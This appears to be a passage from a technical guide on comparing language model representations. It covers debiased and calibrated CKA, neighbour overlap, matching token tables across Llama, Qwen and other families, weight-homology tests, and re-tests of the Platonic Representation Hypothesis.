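Here T is the sum of the products of matching entries, S_K and S_L are the sums of all entries in each table, and R is the dot product of the two lists of row sums. Dividing H(K, L) by √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)) gives debiased CKA.

Shi and colleagues show that the average debiased CKA over all re-pairings is exactly 0, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,000 items. Slightly negative scores are therefore normal. With very few items, a pairing can still score high by chance, even though the average is 0. In the four-point example, debiased CKA is 1 for eight of the 24 pairings and −0.5 for the other sixteen.

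*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) uses ordinary and debiased CKA to compare a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with unrelated random matrices that have from 10 to 250,000 columns. As the number of columns increases, ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 by the paper's formula, while debiased CKA stays at 0.

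They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. The recordings came from fMRI, which measures blood flow, and MEG, which measures magnetic fields. With ordinary CKA, the correct picture order scored only slightly higher than a shuffled one for fMRI, and no higher for MEG. Debiased CKA was 0 for random numbers and for shuffled recordings. With the correct order, it was slightly above 0 for fMRI but still 0 for MEG. Debiased CKA also reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble the networks' early layers and later areas resemble later layers.

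The formula for the average CKA score of shuffled data depends only on the two participation ratios, which shuffling doesn't change. This explains the shuffled scores more simply than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary CKA partly responds to a general structure in brain activity that survives shuffling.

A further test shuffled a growing share of the recordings. The debiased CKA score fell gradually where it had indicated a match and did not change elsewhere. The same test would work for two language models. If mispairing half the tokens hardly lowers the score, the score depends little on how the tokens are paired.

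Debiased CKA has a bias of its own when the coordinates are only a sample from a larger set, like the few hundred neurons that an electrode array can record. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, traced it to the denominator, which compares each set of vectors with itself. Every coordinate there meets its own copy, and this makes the denominator too large. On average the score shrinks by a factor of about

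1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of sampled coordinates and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full sets. Two perfectly matching sets with a participation ratio of 300 would score about 0.4 if one recorded 200 coordinates from each. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that skips the pairs in which a coordinate meets itself. For Llama and Qwen all coordinates are available, so the problem arises mainly when someone keeps a random subset of them to save memory.

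No correction can remove the bias entirely when both items and coordinates are samples. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Centered Kernel Distance* with a family of cases. Each coordinate of the second model follows one pattern with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, while the first model uses only the first pattern. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), which is not a polynomial in p. The expected value of any estimate from a fixed number of coordinates is a polynomial in p, so it cannot equal the true CKA over a whole range of p. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimate of the squared Procrustes distance.

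The distance that Xiong and colleagues study instead uses the same three ingredients as CKA but adds and subtracts them:

CKD² = H(X, X) + H(Y, Y) − 2H(X, Y)

The distance is calculated without division, so unbiased estimates of its three terms give an unbiased estimate of the whole. The error shrinks as one samples more items and coordinates, at a rate that does not depend on the number of input dimensions. But the distance changes if one model's vectors are longer than the other's, and that difference is usually irrelevant when comparing Llama with Qwen. Scaling both sets of vectors to the same overall size would require division, which would bring back the bias. A distance of zero means a perfect match, so one still needs shuffled pairs to estimate the distance between unrelated models.

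### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate formula for each score. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any similarity score with a known maximum. For one pair of layers or token tables it has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
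3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. Subtract the threshold and rescale, so that a perfect match stays at 1 and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

For a score with a maximum of 1, the last step is

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.85 and shuffled pairs scored about 0.80. Calibration brings the score to about 0.25, the true value. Real embeddings will rarely give such a close match, because their variance is uneven.

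The same shuffles give a p-value. One counts the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, adds 1, and divides by the number of shuffles plus 1. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.005. With thousands of tokens, even a very weak relation can reach this minimum, so the p-value doesn't measure how closely two models match.

The shuffles take little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, because each one only reorders dot products or neighbour lists that have already been computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles for one pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap. Procrustes and CCA take longer because each shuffle needs a new matrix decomposition.

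### When the score is the best of many

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 and 28 layers give 896 comparisons. Even if the models have nothing in common, the highest of 896 scores will fall toward the high end of the range that chance produces. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so chance has more opportunities to produce a high score.

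The remedy is to repeat the whole search for every shuffle. Each round applies the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes all 896 scores, and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from the 200 scores kept, one per round. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which affects how many of the comparisons are effectively independent.

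Gröger and colleagues tested both procedures on artificial data:

- *Width.* They drew two unrelated sets of vectors, with 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 coordinates, from a bell-shaped distribution and from others with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of coordinates to items. Calibrated scores stayed at 0, and no more than 5 percent of the comparisons came out as false matches, as intended.
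- *Hidden signal.* When they added a shared component, the procedure detected it more and more often as it grew stronger. When they instead buried a shared component in noise, raw scores remained around 0.4 to 0.6 after nothing detectable was left, while calibrated scores fell to about 0.
- *Depth.* They built pairs of "models" from 2 to 128 layers of pure random numbers. The best raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the increase.

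For a single pair of layers, calibrated CKA also closely matched debiased CKA. These tests show that the procedure rarely reports a match where none exists. They are weaker evidence that it ranks real models correctly, and Shi and colleagues found a way it can misrank them.

The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for a best-of-layers score, even if the models match best at other layers. Suppose one pair of models has a best CKA of 0.50 and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.20. Its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.38. A second pair has a best CKA of 0.55, but one of its layers has a chance level of 0.40. Its calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.25, so it ranks below the first pair despite its higher CKA. This can happen even if the second pair's best-matching layers score far above their own chance level.

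Something similar happened with the first generation of Llama models. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with a set of vision models. It was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 afterwards, although with only three sizes neither figure is strong evidence on its own. This matters because Gröger and colleagues used calibrated best-of-layers scores to dispute the claim that larger models converge. Choosing the layers in advance avoids the mismatch, as does using neighbour overlap or debiased CKA, whose chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

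### Which baseline answers which doubt

Shuffling all the pairs tests only whether sample size and dimension alone could explain the score. A score above this baseline shows that the two models have something in common, but that may be only a rough sorting into groups.

To test whether the models agree on anything finer than the groups, one can shuffle items only within each group, swapping animals with animals and numbers with numbers. In the earlier example, swapping "cat" and "dog" in model A still left a CKA of 0.996. That is far above the average of 0.37 from free shuffling, but slightly below the average of 0.998 from shuffling within the two groups, so the score shows no sign of agreement beyond the groups. For token tables, the groups could be topics, writing systems or bands of word frequency. Gröger and colleagues also recommend restricted shuffles because their guarantee against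 false matches assumes that items are interchangeable, and clustered items are not.

Hidden states from two models given the same texts may agree merely because the texts share words, whatever the models have learned. Running untrained networks with random weights on those texts shows how much agreement arises this way. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks and found a calibrated CKA of 0, but this cannot hold in general. In an example by Chun and colleagues, each coordinate is a random weighted sum of the same inputs, and the true CKA between two such sets is exactly 1, because enough random sums preserve the similarities among the inputs. The agreement is weaker when the inputs have many more dimensions than the network has coordinates. The baseline therefore has to come from untrained copies of the actual models, run on the actual texts.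 This check is unnecessary for token tables, because the rows of an untrained table are random numbers unrelated to the other model's.

A perfect score of 1 is often the wrong standard for a good match, because two training runs with the same data and design can differ. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any training-set size reached a CKA of 0.99. Pairs reliably reached that score when the networks were trained with weight decay and enough data.

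A better upper reference is the score between two models that should be alike, such as two sizes of Llama 3, or copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Chun and colleagues use the similarity between two monkeys' brains as the benchmark for the similarity between a monkey's brain and a network. If Llama and Qwen scored 0.40 on some measure and two Llama models scored 0.45, the difference between the families would be small, even though 0.40 is far from 1. The reference has to use the same items, since the number of items can affect the two scores differently. In Shi and colleagues' data, neighbour overlap between copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, hardly changed as the number of items grew, while overlap between vision and language models fell steeply.

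### What to report

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* is a recent example of the minimum: *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 shuffled scores as the baseline for its CKA, along with a p-value. A comparison of two language models should state:

- which vectors it compares (token table, output table or hidden states, and from which layers), how many items there are, and how someone chose them
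- the exact score, including the distance, the value of k, and whether CKA is ordinary or debiased
- every preprocessing step, since in one family of models Shi and colleagues saw the trend of CKA with size go from 0.70 to −1.00 when they scaled vectors to equal length without first clipping extreme values
- the raw score next to the mean and spread of at least 200 shuffled scores
- the number of layer pairs in any search for the best score, with a threshold from repeating the whole search
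- the result of shuffling within groups, if the items fall into obvious groups
- the score of at least one pair of models that should match closely, on the same items

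## Comparing the token tables of Llama, Qwen and other models

The token table is the easiest part of a language model to compare because it comes with the downloaded weights, and comparing it doesn't require running the model or choosing texts. Two untrained tables have nothing in common, so any similarity between trained ones comes from what the models learned or from an earlier model that both were built from. Most of the work is pairing the rows correctly and removing patterns that would make almost any two tables look alike.

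### Pairing the rows

Rows from different models have to be matched by spelling because the same token can have different row numbers. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists "the" with a space in front as row 279 in both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but a full stop followed by a line break as row 627 in Llama 3 and row 624 in Qwen 2.5. The two vocabularies start from the same list, but their row numbers later diverge, probably because Qwen left out the multi-digit numbers.

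Tokenizers mark a leading space in different ways. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 store " the" as "Ġthe", while Mistral stores it as "▁the", so a program that compares the raw strings treats these as different tokens. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) counts 24,184 tokens that Llama 2 shares with Mistral, but only 9,651 that it shares with Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's. Unconverted markers probably explain much of the drop, since Llama 2 uses the same marker as Mistral, and the paper's printed sample of tokens common to all the models includes none with a leading space.

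The safest fix is to convert one marker into the other, as Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) did in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) instead strips the markers. Stripping them is harmless for counting vocabulary, but it merges "house" with " house", which are separate tokens with their own vectors.

Llama and Qwen share most of their tokens. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) report that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 share about 110,000 tokens, or 86 percent of Llama's vocabulary. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) reports 109,566 shared tokens for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The table also includes counts from *CSD* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones that use a different tokenizer. For the two Qwen generations,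 it uses *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026). Gemma is Google's series of open models, and Phi is Microsoft's.

| Vocabularies | Shared tokens | Share of the first | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 | 108,581 | 85% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini | 102,149 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | 94,932 | 36% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 and Phi-4-mini | 130,704 | 50% | 65% |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 131,612 | 87% | 53% |

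As the last row shows, even two generations of one series can need matching.

Shared tokens are more common in ordinary text than these percentages suggest. *CSD* aligned pairs of tokenizers' versions of the same text and found that 98 percent of the matching stretches were a single token in both Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, compared with 91 percent for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

But the shared tokens are not a fair sample of either vocabulary. Wen-Yi and Mimno found an average overlap of 60 percent among six models, much of it in the Latin alphabet. For Llama and Qwen, most of the shared tokens probably come from the list that both companies started from, so comparing only those tokens leaves out much of what each company added for other languages. Even if the shared tokens matched, we would learn little about how the two models arrange Thai or Arabic tokens.

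### The missing numbers

Number tokens are the hardest to match between models. Goddard and Fernandes Neto report that Llama 3 has 1,110 of them, which equals the number of possible strings of one, two or three digits. Qwen 2.5 has only the ten single digits, so at most ten number tokens can be paired, and at least 1,100 of Llama's have no match.

*CSD* lists frequent unmatched tokens in the worked solutions to 1,319 school maths problems. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, these are "10", "20" and "12", and "10" and "20" each occur more than 1,200 times. Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspect that this mismatch is why a model loses much of its arithmetic ability when they transplant another model's tokenizer into it.

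A plot of Llama's token table may thus show a large cluster of numbers that a plot of Qwen's cannot, even if the two models are otherwise similar. Any comparison of numbers across the two models has to rely on the ten digits, or on number words such as "three" and "seven" that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

### Cleaning the vectors

Some shared tokens hardly ever occurred in training. The near-zero rows that Liu and colleagues report in Llama-3.1-8B are an example, and they point in random directions. Such rows only mildly distort a comparison of raw cosines, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to everything.

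Centring, which subtracts the average vector from every row, makes the problem of untrained tokens worse. If the average is m, a row that is almost zero becomes almost exactly −m. All the near-zero rows then point the same way, so scattered noise becomes a tight cluster. If both models have the same untrained tokens, the cluster appears in both and raises the score. One therefore has to drop these rows before computing the average. Their short length identifies them in an untied model but may not in a tied one, where counting how often each token occurs in a large sample of text is more reliable.

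Centring is still necessary, because token tables often have a strong direction that most rows share to some degree. The trouble starts when a token's position along this direction depends on how common the token is. Write each vector, scaled to length 1, as

eᵢ = aᵢu + rᵢ

where u is the shared direction and rᵢ is a remainder at right angles to it. If the remainders are random, the cosine between two tokens is about aᵢaⱼ. Suppose that half the tokens are rare, with a = 0.7, and half are common, with a = 0.1. Two rare tokens then have a cosine of about 0.49, a rare and a common one 0.07, and two common ones 0.01.

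If a second model has the same values of a but completely unrelated remainders, the correlation between the two models' cosines is about 0.99 with 2,048 coordinates, even though the models share only which tokens are rare. Centring lowers the correlation only to about 0.97, because it removes the average of a but leaves the difference between rare and common tokens. Removing the direction u from both tables lowers it to about 0. Shuffling only within frequency bands also exposes the problem, because the shuffled score is as high as the real one.

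Gemma-2-2B seems to have such a direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives a singular value of about 410 for the model's strongest direction and 107 for the next, so the strongest accounts for nearly 15 times as much of the vectors' total squared length. The tokens furthest along it include "myself" and "pleasure" spelled with the old long s, which suggests that it separates rare tokens from common ones. The earlier check for outlier coordinates will also reveal such a direction, because it measures how much variance the top few directions hold.

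Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, hubness. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Lee and colleagues' neighbour lists for one GPT-2 model contain likely examples. The fragment "theless" is a neighbour of "But", "conspiring" and "oit", and "mathemat" is a neighbour of "acial", "ussed" and "oit". If the same three hubs were among every token's ten neighbours in two models, the overlap would be at least 0.3 even if the models shared no other neighbours. Shuffling all the pairs doesn't expose this, because it also scrambles which tokens are hubs.

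Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TokAlign++*, face the same problem when they match tokens across vocabularies, and they correct for it with an adjusted similarity:

CSLS(x, y) = 2cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest neighbours in the other vocabulary, and r(y) is the same average for y. A hub is close to many tokens, so its r is large, which lowers its adjusted similarity to each of them. One can also apply this correction within a single table before listing each token's neighbours, by taking both averages over that table.

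### Models of the same family

Lee and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of token tables in current language models. They studied four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models (1B, 3B, 8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) and three sizes of Gemma 2. They compared models only within a family, where a shared tokenizer makes pairing the rows trivial. They did not compare Llama with Qwen or Gemma.

To compare the overall arrangement of tokens, they drew the same 20,000 random tokens from each model in a family, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated these similarities between models. With about 200 million pairs, chance cannot produce a noticeable correlation. Most models correlated highly with others in their family, even though their vectors have different numbers of coordinates. The correlation between a Llama 3 base model and its instruction-tuned version was always near 1,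 so the later training hardly moved the tokens relative to one another.

The two exceptions were the untied Llama 3 models (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) and Gemma 2. The input tables of these Llama 3 models do not match the rest of the family, even though their output tables do. Lee and colleagues leave the reason open, but the pattern fits the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, which covers the output table but not a separate input table. The Gemma 2 models had low correlations even though their tables are tied, so tying does not guarantee a match.

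Two things weaken the high correlations as evidence that models arrive at the same arrangement independently. First, Lee and colleagues describe no centring and no check for frequency, and the calculation above shows how much a frequency direction alone can contribute. Second, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, that is, by removing parts of it, so the small models may have inherited their geometry instead of learning it again. The GPT-2 results are better evidence because, as far as is known, OpenAI trained those models separately.

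Lee and colleagues also compared how each token sits among its ten nearest neighbours, using the reconstruction weights described earlier. For most tokens in the output tables of the two Llama 3 models, the two lists of weights had a high cosine similarity. Random neighbours would give a cosine of almost 0, because two random sets of ten from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens share fewer than 0.001 tokens on average. Some tokens did score 0, and Lee and colleagues suggest that these were hardly trained, like "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that rarely appears in that model's training text.

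The other tables showed the same trend, including Llama 3's input tables and those of Gemma 2. The Gemma 2 models seem to be more alike in which neighbours each token has than in the overall shape of their embeddings.

A third measure asks how many dimensions the region around a token occupies. One takes the token's 1,200 nearest neighbours, finds their principal directions, and counts how many are needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. Some values for the medium-sized GPT-2 model, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, are:

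| Token | Dimensions | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| 450 | 531 | 550, 850, 460, 475 |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| a random vector | about 605 | ranch, aval, neighb, Station |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, Sov |

Tokens with lower values tend to have neighbours that make sense together. But the range is narrow, and several tokens have higher values than the random vector, so this only modestly supports the claim that tokens occupy a low-dimensional surface. The two lowest values belong to two- and three-digit numbers, which are the tokens that Llama and Qwen do not share.

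Lee and colleagues computed this count for 500 tokens per model and correlated the results between models. The counts agreed well within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but again not within Gemma 2. This is compatible with Gemma 2's good results on reconstruction weights, which depend on only ten neighbours of each token rather than 1,200. The count is also a weak test of shared geometry, because a token can have the same count in two models, such as 577, but entirely different neighbours.

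They went on to carry directions that steer behaviour from one model to another with a map fitted on output tables, again within families.

### XLM-R, mT5 and BLOOM

In 2023, Wen-Yi and Mimno compared the token tables of three families of multilingual models. Meta's XLM-R is trained to fill in masked words, Google's mT5 to restore missing passages, and BLOOM, from an international research project, to predict the next token, as Llama and Qwen are. For the 45,000 tokens that all three families share, Wen-Yi and Mimno found each token's 100 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model, then counted how many neighbours each pair of models had in common.

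| Models | Shared neighbours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| XLM-R models with each other | up to 60 |
| mT5 models | 20–30 |
| BLOOM 3B with other models | 15–20 |
| BLOOM 1.1B with other models | 5–10 |
| Expected by chance | 0.2 |

Wen-Yi and Mimno called BLOOM significantly different from the rest, and it is when compared with XLM-R's figure of 60. But even the smaller BLOOM model shares at least 20 times as many neighbours with the others as a random pairing would, given the chance level of k/(n − 1). The families share some neighbours, though far fewer than models within one family do.

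In the same study, a closer look at two large models, XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL, found a real difference in how they organise tokens. A token's 50 nearest neighbours include on average 1.6 kinds of character (a writing system, or a class such as digits or punctuation) in XLM-R-XL and 7.6 in mT5-XL. In XLM-R-XL, the neighbours of "Nike" include Adidas, Sony, Samsung and Toyota. In mT5-XL, they include Adidas and Reebok along with "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script. XLM-R-XL groups tokens mainly by language, while mT5-XL groups them largely by meaning across languages, although neither was explicitly trained to do so.

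They also drew both tables in two dimensions with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. Numbers formed a cluster in mT5-XL but were scattered in XLM-R-XL. So not every language model has a cluster of numbers, one of the first features people look for in such plots.

A second score suggested much greater similarity. Wen-Yi and Mimno computed canonical angles, which measure how closely the directions available in one table can line up with those in the other, and reported the largest cosine. It was about 0.99 between XLM-R models and 0.95 to 0.97 for mT5, against at most 0.27 for a random matrix. But the largest cosine describes only the best-matching pair of directions, and Wen-Yi and Mimno call it an upper bound on how well a rotation could work. If the tables are not centred, that best direction may be little more than the part that nearly all tokens share. Two tables can therefore reach 0.99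 and differ in every other direction, so the neighbour counts are more informative.

### Detecting copied models

Researchers who try to catch companies copying one another's models also align token tables, and at first sight their findings count against the cross-family claim. Zhang and Goldstein built a test that asks whether two models descend from the same initial weights. For token tables it works as follows:

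1. Take the rows for the shared tokens from both models, E and E′.
2. Find the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set closest to the other. This is ordinary Procrustes alignment.
3. Find the reordering of coordinates P that resembles Q most closely, and measure the resemblance by c, the sum of the entries of Q at the positions where P has a 1. If Q is exactly a reordering of n coordinates, c equals n.
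4. Bound the probability of so close a resemblance by p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! appears because the test picks the best of n! possible reorderings. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 coordinates, the bound falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 102.

A model's internal space can be rotated without changing its output, so training has no tendency to rotate it. Two models that start from the same weights therefore keep roughly the same axes, however long they train. If they start from independent weights, their axes are unrelated and Q should be a random rotation.

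Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random starting points and two sets of training text, one from the general web and one mathematical. Models with the same starting point matched clearly, but those with different starting points showed no significant match, even when trained on the same text. The test also identified every known case of common descent among 25 published models, including several Llama and Qwen models. It found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which two Chinese companies developed independently.

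The test measures how close Q is to a reordering of the coordinates, not how well Q makes the two tables fit, so it does not show that unrelated models have different geometries. If model B's table were an exact copy of model A's turned by a random rotation, the fit would be perfect and the test would still detect nothing. Step 2 produces the singular values needed to judge the fit, but the test does not use them.

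Conversely, evidence that two models share ancestry doesn't show that they arrange their tokens similarly. The test links Llama-3.1-8B to its pruned descendant Llama-3.2-1B with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸, but the 8B model's token table was among those that correlated poorly within the family in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

The statistic c also does not measure the degree of difference between token tables. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the token table of Qwen3-0.6B, as large as the values already there. The model's accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, close to guessing, but c fell only from 1,024 to 1,022.

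Zhang and Goldstein replaced the token table of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a table of zeros for a different tokenizer, then continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens of text, 110 of the new table's 896 coordinates matched the original ones. After 4.8 billion, all of them did. The layers above the table evidently determine its orientation, so that orientation is a property of the whole network.

### Scores across current families

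A few studies do measure shape or neighbours across current model families. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words they all share, which gives 207 pairs of models from different families. The debiased CKA between their output tables was 0.64. This similarity is substantial, and because the score is debiased, width does not explain it. In the simplified case described earlier, it would correspond to a correlation of 0.8 between matching coordinates.

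This is the strongest evidence so far that separately developed models arrange tokens alike, but it covers only part of the claim. It concerns output tables, where Lee and colleagues also found the better agreement. The words compared are common to 23 vocabularies, so they are likely to be frequent, and the result may not extend to rare words and fragments. Shuffling words within groups and frequency bands would show whether the agreement goes beyond what those groups and bands explain.

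*Aligned at the Start* (2024) compared the input tables of models with similar sizes but different architectures. It measured how much the k nearest neighbours of shared tokens overlapped, with k from 3 to 50, and describes the agreement as "moderate to high". This is consistent with the BLOOM figures in direction, though perhaps not in magnitude.

Comparing models indirectly, through human ratings, needs more care. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) tests the token embeddings of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models against people's ratings of 301 words on 28 features of meaning. This tests whether each model resembles human judgement, but not whether the models resemble one another. If two models each had a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, the correlation between the models could be anything from −0.28 to 1. If both correlations with the ratings are equal,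 they must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between the models.

*TokenPrint* (2026), another method for tracing copied models, compares Qwen with Llama three quarters of the way through the layers rather than in the token tables. On its score, two Qwen models were about six times as similar as a Qwen and a Llama model, though the difference largely disappeared on computer code. The part of the score that came by chance from the vocabularies alone was 0.027 for pairs of Llama models and 0.128 for pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, so a raw score would have exaggerated the similarity among the Qwen models.

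Anyone can compute a similarity score for a particular Llama model and a particular Qwen model from their downloaded token tables, but the choice of models matters as much as the choice of score. A model's name can be misleading about which model it was built from. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama 3.1 model that DeepSeek trained further, according to *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), so comparing it with Llama would test similarity within one family.

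The comparison also depends on whether each model ties its input and output tables. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-1.5B both do, so they can be compared fairly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B are both untied, so their input and output tables need separate scores. If the pattern within Llama 3 carries over, the output tables will agree better than the input tables. A low score between an untied model's input table and a tied model's table would be hard to interpret, because the tied table is also used for output.

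With about 109,000 shared tokens and k = 10, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is 0.009 percent. An overlap of 1 percent would be more than 100 times that, so beating chance is too easy a test. Shuffling tokens within frequency bands gives a stricter baseline. Comparing Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on the same tokens can provide an upper reference, but both descend from the 8B model and may agree more than two independently trained models of one family would.

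## Comparing what models compute from whole texts

Token tables only contain vectors for single tokens, and most of Llama's number tokens have no match in Qwen. Comparing whole texts avoids both problems. At the end of a number such as 450, each model has a hidden state that can reflect the whole number, regardless of how the tokenizer splits it. But the researcher has to choose the texts, the layer, and a way to turn many hidden states into one vector, and each choice can change the score a great deal.

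### From a text to one vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give both models exactly the same texts, with the same wording around them.
2. Record the hidden states after several layers of each model.
3. Reduce each text to one vector per layer, either by taking the hidden state of its last token or by averaging over all its tokens.
4. Use these vectors as the rows of X and Y, and compute a score and its shuffled baseline.

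The choice of layer matters because a text's nearest neighbours change with depth in a model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, with Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. For one text, the ten nearest neighbours at Llama's layer 30 did not overlap with those at its layer 10, but they largely matched those at Gemma's layer 40. Llama's layer 10 resembled Gemma's layer 20, where the neighbours seemed to share little more than a mention of Twitter. Layers are therefore easier to match by relative depth than by number, but only roughly, because layer 10 is 31 percent of the way through Llama and layer 20 is 48 percent through Gemma.

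Averaging over tokens introduces a dependence on length, as *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) points out. A simple model shows why. Suppose each token's hidden state is m + r, where m is the same for all tokens and r is an unrelated remainder with squared length s². Averaging T tokens keeps m but shrinks the squared length of the remainder to s²/T, so two unrelated texts of T tokens have a cosine similarity of about

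cos ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²/T)

If ‖m‖² equals s², the cosine similarity is 0.50 for single tokens, 0.91 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.99 for texts of 100, so long texts score as similar whatever they are about. In the paper's own data, Python stood out from other programming languages under cosine similarity because its code takes fewer tokens, and the effect disappeared under CKA.

The distances are a bigger worry when comparing two language models. In the same simple model, the squared distance between texts i and j is about s²/Tᵢ + s²/Tⱼ. Two language models with unrelated remainders would then agree on nearly all distances, and in both, the longest texts would be every text's nearest neighbours. As with hubs in token tables, shuffling all the texts doesn't reveal this problem. To address it, one can use texts of similar length, shuffle only within bands of text length, or centre the vectors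 and then scale each to unit norm.

Using the last token's vector avoids averaging, and in models like Llama and Qwen the last token is the only one whose vector can depend on the whole text. But if every prompt ends in the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:", the embedding layer returns the same vector for every text. Centring then turns these vectors into zeros, and CKA becomes 0 divided by 0, which many programs report as 0.

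This probably happened in *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), a study of reasoning problems that reports a CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer and attributes it to the models' different tokenizers. But unless all the vectors in one model are identical, ordinary CKA on 800 problems averages at least 1/799, or about 0.0013, even for randomly paired vectors. Prompts ending in different tokens would also have raised the score, because both models would have grouped them by those tokens. A score of 0 at the embedding layer therefore doesn't show whether the models' token tables match.

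An outlying hidden state in only one model lowers CKA, but if the same item is an extreme outlier in both sets, it dominates both tables of dot products and the score approaches 1. This may explain why *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports an ordinary CKA of 0.9997 between English and French text inside Mistral-7B, although the paper presents it as real convergence.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its re-tests

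Much of the recent interest in comparing hidden states comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues published in 2024. They conjectured that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the hypothesis treats images and texts as different shadows of the same world.

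The main evidence came from comparing vision models, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received the captions. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's hidden states over tokens, computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and kept the highest value. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

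Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 picture–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models, and calibrated each best-of-layers score by shuffling. The models' widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of items. For random data of those widths, ordinary CKA would range from about 0.16 to 0.89, so wider models had a large advantage. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

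| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

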